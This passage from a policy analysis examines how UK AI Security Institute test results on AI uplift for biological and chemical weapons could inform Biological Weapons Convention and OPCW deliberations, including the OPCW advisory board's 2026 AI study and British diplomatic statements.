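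That information would help members decide what to do. If models mostly help people plan, and the laboratory work remains difficult, governments would get good results from supervising laboratories and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The University of Cambridge's engineering biology centre has made a similar argument, calling the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point". If models began to help beginners with the laboratory work too, those measures would still be useful, but governments would have more reason to control the models themselves. The institute's study of novices and the trial by Hong and colleagues examined different parts of this question.

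The companies could supply some of this evidence, and they know their models better than anyone, but they also want to sell those models. A government tester with nothing to sell is a useful check on what the companies tell delegates, even though it relies on their goodwill.

The evidence goes out of date quickly, since models released in 2025 will be about two years old by the 2027 conference. This is a reason to want yearly reports from the new mechanism and not to expect one striking British result to settle anything. Measured evidence is more likely to affect which subjects the members study than to change what Russia, Iran or the United States will accept.

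### Objections from other members, and possible replies

Under the consensus rule, a single delegation could stop members from adopting any conclusion about AI, but it could not stop the UK from submitting a paper. Russia halted the debate at the 2025 annual meeting, but members still put 44 working papers on the record. A paper that nobody discusses achieves little, though, and the bigger risk is that consensus rules also govern the new science mechanism. If every expert on the Reporting Committee had to agree, one government's nominee could block a finding that AI helps novices.

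A partial remedy is to let the committee publish a finding together with any objections to it. CBW Events' *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2024) reports that many delegations stressed the value of including minority opinions. According to UNIDIR (2026), speakers with experience of other advisory bodies made the same point at a Geneva event in August. The UK would have to accept that its finding might sometimes be the minority view. At the December session, British diplomats would probably do more for the institute's work by securing this rule than by presenting new test results.

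Other states also cannot repeat tests whose tasks are secret, and asking them to trust the British government is a poor alternative. In 2002 the government published a dossier stating that Iraq had biological weapons. The dossier relied on intelligence that other countries could not check, and no stockpiles were found after the invasion. Some delegations would remember the dossier if a British official cited a secret test.

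A better answer is to give delegates a test their own scientists can run. The institute could publish a harmless task, like its exercise with pesticide-resistant petunias, together with the marking scheme and results for a model anyone can download. Scientists in Brazil or India could then repeat it. A Chinese model such as Kimi K3 might be a good choice, since no British or American company controls it. Repeating the task would check the institute's method but not its secret results, and novices in another country might perform differently because of their schooling or language. Still, a delegate whose own scientists had obtained similar figures would have less reason to doubt the results the institute keeps secret.

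The treaty binds states, but Article IV requires each state to prevent biological weapons on its own territory, including those made by terrorists. In August 2026 the UK was planning measures to do this, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The objection about individuals is therefore partly a misunderstanding of the treaty, and a finding about novices is relevant to discussions of national laws.

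A British delegate who urged other countries to control their AI laboratories would face the awkward question of why the UK cannot require a company to hand over a model. The delegate would be more persuasive reporting what the UK does and admitting where it falls short.

Tests on trained teams would be more relevant to Lentzos's concern about states. But publishing the results would also be more dangerous, since a government might learn from them where AI would be worth using in a secret weapons programme.

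The suspicion that AI risk is a pretext for restricting technology is the hardest of these objections to answer, because it has some basis. Importing and exporting countries have argued for decades about refused export licences. Iran's 2023 paper on the urgent need to make advances in biology available to developing countries was one of the three most cited in that year's debate on science. The UK has raised its concerns about AI in the Australia Group's talks on export controls. A delegate from outside that group could reasonably wonder whether a British test shown in Geneva would later be used to justify refusing a licence.

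The UK can't honestly promise that its findings will never influence export controls. In Geneva, it can ask for something other than controls, such as a scientific study, and present benefits along with risks. A model that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed would also help an inexperienced vaccine laboratory. The UK and other donors already help pay for experts from developing countries to attend these meetings, and supported 33 who came in August. The UK could offer some of them training in testing models, so that they could judge the British evidence for themselves.

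These replies would not persuade a government that has decided to block the process. They are more likely to reassure the many countries that support the new mechanism but worry about who will control it.

### What a useful British contribution would contain

The published study of novices could support a modest paper now. A paper worth the attention of a review conference would need more:

- results for models released close to the conference, with full success rates
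- a harmless version of the test that other countries can run, preferably with results from at least one country outside the UK's usual allies
- evidence on laboratory work as well as written plans
- an account of how the same abilities could help with vaccines, diagnosis and monitoring disease
- a request for a temporary working group on AI, with a date for reporting back.

The fifth item matters most because members could agree that experts should examine the British figures without accepting the figures themselves.

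The paper should also be short. Some delegations have only one person available for most of a session, and that person may be covering export controls and verification on the same day. Speakers at the August event on scientific advice said findings have an impact only after someone translates them for diplomats. A two-page paper and a briefing where institute scientists answer questions would probably reach more delegates than a long technical report.

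The UK submitted a 12-page report on science and technology in September 2022, two months before the last review conference, and could do the same for the next one in 2027. The second Trends Report, due by July, should be out in time if the conference again meets late in the year. The UK could submit a paper even if the December session fails, because the treaty already requires review conferences to consider new science. Without the new mechanism, however, members would have no permanent body to follow up on the paper.

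## AI findings at Chemical Weapons Convention meetings

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has the kind of scientific advisory body that delegates in Geneva are still negotiating over. In March 2026 a working group of that body published a 120-page study of AI, and the UK welcomed the study's recommendations. British diplomats had mentioned AI or emerging technology at most of the OPCW's main meetings since mid-2024, but their published statements cite no results from the AI Security Institute.

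### The OPCW's scientific advisers

The treaty provides for a Scientific Advisory Board to advise the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. Its 25 members come from different countries but serve as individual experts. The Director-General can set up a temporary working group of board members and outside specialists to study a subject more closely. Hotchkiss and Clapham write that these groups often last two years and end with recommendations.

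The board discussed AI before the institute existed. It considered uses of AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and included a section on AI in its report to the 2018 review conference. In February 2023 it recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, consulted ten outside experts in April 2024 and announced a working group on AI that July. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat for 190 people from 46 member states. The conference stressed that AI's benefits should reach every region, according to the OPCW (2025).

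The OPCW also gets technical help from designated laboratories, which it has approved to analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks. A laboratory has to keep passing the OPCW's tests to stay designated. The OPCW normally sends parts of the same sample to at least two laboratories, so that no government has to rely on one country's result.

### What the working group found

The working group had one year, 2025, to do its work, and published its conclusions in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Arias asked it to identify AI's risks and opportunities for the treaty in six technical areas, from planning how to make a chemical to training inspectors. He also asked what warning signs might reveal misuse.

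Three of the 15 members worked in the UK: Matthew Gaunt at Cambridge, Anya Gryn'ova at Birmingham and Michael Kuiper at Google DeepMind. Kuiper led one of the four subgroups, but slides from the OPCW (2026) describe him as "of Australia". The group counted 14 countries among its 15 members, so it can have counted at most two members as being from the UK. Nobody from the AI Security Institute or Dstl was a member or an invited speaker, although Google DeepMind provided one member and one speaker.

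On weapons, the group's main concern was that AI could replace some of the practical knowledge chemists gain through experience. The need for that knowledge has been one barrier to making nerve agents and similar poisons, along with the need for ingredients and equipment. The group found that AI tools can now help users choose a chemical route and the conditions for each reaction, which makes planning quicker and less dependent on expertise.

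The group was also concerned about cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. It cited a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. Someone who combined a cloud laboratory with a planning tool could in principle design and make a complex molecule without handling the ingredients. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of what was happening.

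These findings concern what the tools make possible. The group's chapter on making chemicals relies mostly on scientific reviews, policy studies and demonstrations of software. In one widely cited study, researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, but they did not make any of them. The chapter gives no figure for how much better a person performs with a model than without one, which the institute tries to measure.

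Half of the group's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. A few of the others are close to the institute's work: continued monitoring of AI, partnerships with AI developers, and a list of signs that someone is misusing an AI tool. The group suggested that experts from member states could draw up the list at a series of workshops.

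The group's short survey of national efforts on AI security mentioned the institute and cited its homepage. For possible signs of misuse, the group drew on draft guidance from the institute's American counterpart. That guidance was public and practical, so the group could apply it to chemistry without seeing any secret test. A similar British publication could have reached the group without a diplomat's help.

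### The British bodies that deal with the OPCW

Each member of the treaty must have a national authority to deal with the OPCW. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* places the UK's authority in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It was there before the July 2026 reorganisation and very probably still is, because the department survived the changes. Miatta Fahnbulleh became the department's secretary of state on 20 July, according to the UK government's *Secretary of State* page.

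The national authority's work is mostly practical, such as preparing the UK's declarations and handling inspections and licences. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that ministers must report to Parliament on this work every year. CPACC, the arms-control unit, is more likely to write a paper on the dangers of AI. But if the OPCW produces a list of warning signs, the national authority would be an obvious body to explain it to British chemical companies.

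It could also help other countries use the list. The authority works closely with its counterpart in Ghana and previously mentored Zambia's, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. The working group recommended "twinning" countries advanced in AI with less advanced ones. The UK could build on its existing partnerships, with the institute providing the AI expertise.

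As a designated laboratory, Dstl may receive samples from the OPCW and report which chemicals they contain. The OPCW chooses the laboratories for each case, and this work is separate from Dstl's partnership with the institute. It also has a different purpose from the institute's tests. An analysis might show that two samples were made by the same method, but not whether the person who made them had learned the method from a chatbot.

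These arrangements give chemical findings a possible technical route that biological findings lack. The national authority, Dstl and the Scientific Advisory Board were all outside DSIT, and none of them moved to the Cabinet Office with the institute. Once a finding reached Dstl or an OPCW expert, the institute's host department would matter very little. The host could matter before then, because a Cabinet Office introduction might make it easier for the institute to share a secret result with the right people.

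### UK statements from 2024 to 2026

The UK's main statements at the OPCW usually cover AI in a sentence or two near the end. In July 2024 the ambassador, Roper, looked forward to discussing the "threats and opportunities" of new technology (Roper, 2024, *Statement to the 106th Session of the Executive Council*). That October, Roper welcomed the addition of emerging technology to the Council's agenda and the forthcoming conference in Morocco (Roper, 2024, *Statement to the 107th Session of the Executive Council*).

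In the most specific statement, *Statement to the 108th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2025), Roper praised the conference and the OPCW's AI Research Challenge, which the UK was helping to fund. She said both would help members benefit from new technologies and understand the security risks.

Later statements were vaguer. In July 2025, Lillie's *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* said the next Director-General would need to advance work on emerging technologies. In October, the *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* by Rampling, Roper's successor, did not mention the subject. That November, at the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, the UK government said it looked forward to the advisory board's review. In March 2026, Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive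 Council of the OPCW* welcomed the board's recommendations.

Only two of these seven statements refer to AI by name, and none mentions the institute or a test result. The seven do not include what the UK said at the November 2024 Conference or at meetings after March 2026. The UK also had urgent matters to raise, including Russia's use of chemicals in Ukraine, the remains of Syria's weapons programme and reports of attacks in Sudan. A diplomat with a few minutes to speak would reasonably put those before a study of what AI might do.

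The Council has a separate agenda item on emerging technology, which gives delegates more room for detail. The European Union and India both submitted statements under it in March 2026, but the UK does not appear to have done so. The EU welcomed the OPCW's work on the risks and opportunities of AI (Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*). India noted the recommendations but first stressed the "non-discriminatory" application of the treaty's articles on peaceful chemistry (Indian government (2026), *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW*). A British paper on AI risk would have to address that concern in The Hague as well as in Geneva.

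Other countries have also spoken about AI only in general terms. The South Korean government's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) described AI as having a dual nature, and in *Emerging Technology* the American ambassador, Shampaine, praised the working group's guest speakers. A British test result would stand out, so other delegations would probably examine it closely.

### Three ways a result could reach The Hague

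The UK could submit one of the institute's results in a national paper, a Dstl scientist could present it, or the institute could give evidence to the advisory board. All three routes have precedents, but there is no public sign that any has been used for the institute's results.

| Route | Who decides | Public use on AI | Institute's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK national paper | Foreign Office, with other departments | None known from 2024 to 2026 | None known |
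| Dstl scientist | Dstl and the OPCW | A forensic research project | None known |
| Evidence to the advisory board | The board and the Director-General | Talks by companies, universities and other bodies | Institute named, but no result known |

A national paper would be the most direct way to bring the AI Security Institute's findings to these meetings. The *UK National Statement to the Fifth Review Conference* (Roper, 2023) referred to a British working paper in a passage on emerging threats, but the institute did not yet exist. In February 2026 the UK had a joint letter with France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden circulated to the Executive Council. The letter was dated 14 February, the day the five countries accused Russia of poisoning Navalny, and delegations had it nine days later (UK government, *Request for Circulation of a Document*, 2026).

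A paper on an AI test could use the same procedure. The delay would come earlier, in London, where the company, the owners of any secret material and several government departments might all want changes. Delegations would also take the paper as the British government's view, which Russia would have strong reasons to dispute.

Dstl has the best-established route to these meetings. Christopher Timperley, a Dstl chemist, chaired the advisory board when it wrote its 2018 report, which included a section on AI. Dstl later took on one of the four projects in the AI Research Challenge. *Using existing open-source data* (2025), which appears to repost an OPCW announcement, says the project aimed to develop AI tools that find distinctive chemical signatures in laboratory data, so that investigators can compare samples of chemical warfare agents. The teams had until the end of 2025 to report to the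 OPCW's staff.

Dstl's project studies how AI can help investigate attacks, not how AI could help someone carry one out. But it has given scientists at Porton Down recent experience of explaining AI research to the OPCW. The working group also suggested workshops with designated laboratories on AI for chemical analysis. A Dstl scientist could describe the institute's work informally at one of these workshops, if the institute and the AI company agreed.

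Giving evidence to the board would suit the institute best. The working group heard 13 presentations from invited experts, and its terms of reference called for expertise in AI, including ethics and governance, so a tester from the institute would have been a suitable speaker. None appeared, and nobody has explained why. The group may not have asked, the institute may have declined because it could say so little in public, or an official may have briefed the group informally.

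The board is still working on AI, although that working group has finished. The board was due to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW (2025) account of the group's last full meeting. The working group proposed that the OPCW keep following AI through staff assessments, meetings of experts or smaller groups of board members. The board reported on new science before each of the last three review conferences, and the next conference is due around 2028. The institute therefore has time to run a chemical study that the board could use.

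### The shortage of chemical evidence

The institute could offer the board very little today, because it has published few chemical results and no figure for novices attempting chemical work.

This is a serious weakness, but it matters less when compared with the working group's own evidence. The group concluded that AI lowers barriers to planning, but it cited no trial that measured by how much. Even a small study of novices attempting a harmless chemical task would therefore add something new, especially if the institute published success rates, which it left out of its virology study.

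The institute's staff are experienced in making AI systems fail, and could also advise the OPCW on how to test AI tools before inspectors depend on them. This advice would require no evidence of uplift. The OPCW is considering tools to read declarations, answer inspectors' questions and identify chemicals. The working group warned that an attacker might design a hazardous compound so that an AI detector mistook it for something safe. The OPCW might find the institute's advice easier to accept than a British claim about the danger of AI, because the advice would be useful even to members who doubted the claim.

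### Experts who do not speak for governments

A finding by the advisory board does not commit any government. The board advises the Director-General, who decides what to do with the advice, and member states must agree to anything that requires new obligations or money. The UK also cannot tell Gaunt or Gryn'ova what to conclude. If ministers want the OPCW to adopt a particular policy on AI, they still need diplomats to argue for it.

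The working group's independence is an advantage, though, when a scientific question is disputed. The group included people employed in China, South Africa, Morocco and the United States, held one of its meetings in Shanghai, and agreed its findings by consensus. A government that dismissed a British paper as political would find it harder to dismiss the same result from this group. British diplomats could then cite the group's conclusion without having to defend the institute's secret methods.

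The group is independent of governments but not entirely of AI companies. Kuiper worked for Google DeepMind, and the group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help draft its report. Neither fact discredits the conclusions, which members reviewed and agreed, but a sceptical delegate could raise them.

The board is also slow. It recommended close monitoring of AI in February 2023, but the detailed study appeared three years later, after companies had repeatedly replaced their leading models. Advice this slow can help the OPCW decide what to monitor or which staff to hire, but a warning about one new model would need a faster channel, such as a national paper or a private briefing.

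### Verification based on declarations

Much of the OPCW's routine work is checking what members declare. The UK supports a return to 241 industry inspections a year, which the OPCW's budget provides for in 2027. An untrained person following a chatbot's advice at home would not appear in any declaration, so more inspections would do little to catch them.

AI could widen this gap. The working group warned that design tools might find dangerous chemicals, or ways of making known ones, that the lists do not cover. In a statement on the OPCW's website, Ghionis (2025) of the University of Sussex also asked how AI could "open new routes around existing controls". The declarations are also hard to analyse, because nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries that submit them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, and staff have to type in the data.

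The counter-argument is that the treaty's ban is much broader than its lists and routine inspections, and that the OPCW can investigate an attack whatever poison was used. When the UK and its partners accused Russia of killing Navalny with epibatidine, the OPCW's Director-General confirmed that the treaty covered the toxin. Members can also extend the lists, as they did in 2019 when they added the Novichok nerve agents after the Salisbury attack. Governments must also make it a crime for people on their territory to develop chemical weapons, and evidence about novices is directly relevant to how well they enforce that law.

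The working group proposed that the OPCW first use AI to look for gaps in the lists of controlled chemicals, by mapping the chemicals most similar to known weapons and searching for ways to make weapons from ingredients that governments do not control. The results could show members which chemicals to add to the lists. They would also be a severe information hazard, since a terrorist could use the map to choose a chemical that nobody was monitoring. The institute has withheld dangerous results since 2023, so its advice on who should see the map, and in how much detail, might be more useful to the OPCW than its test scores.
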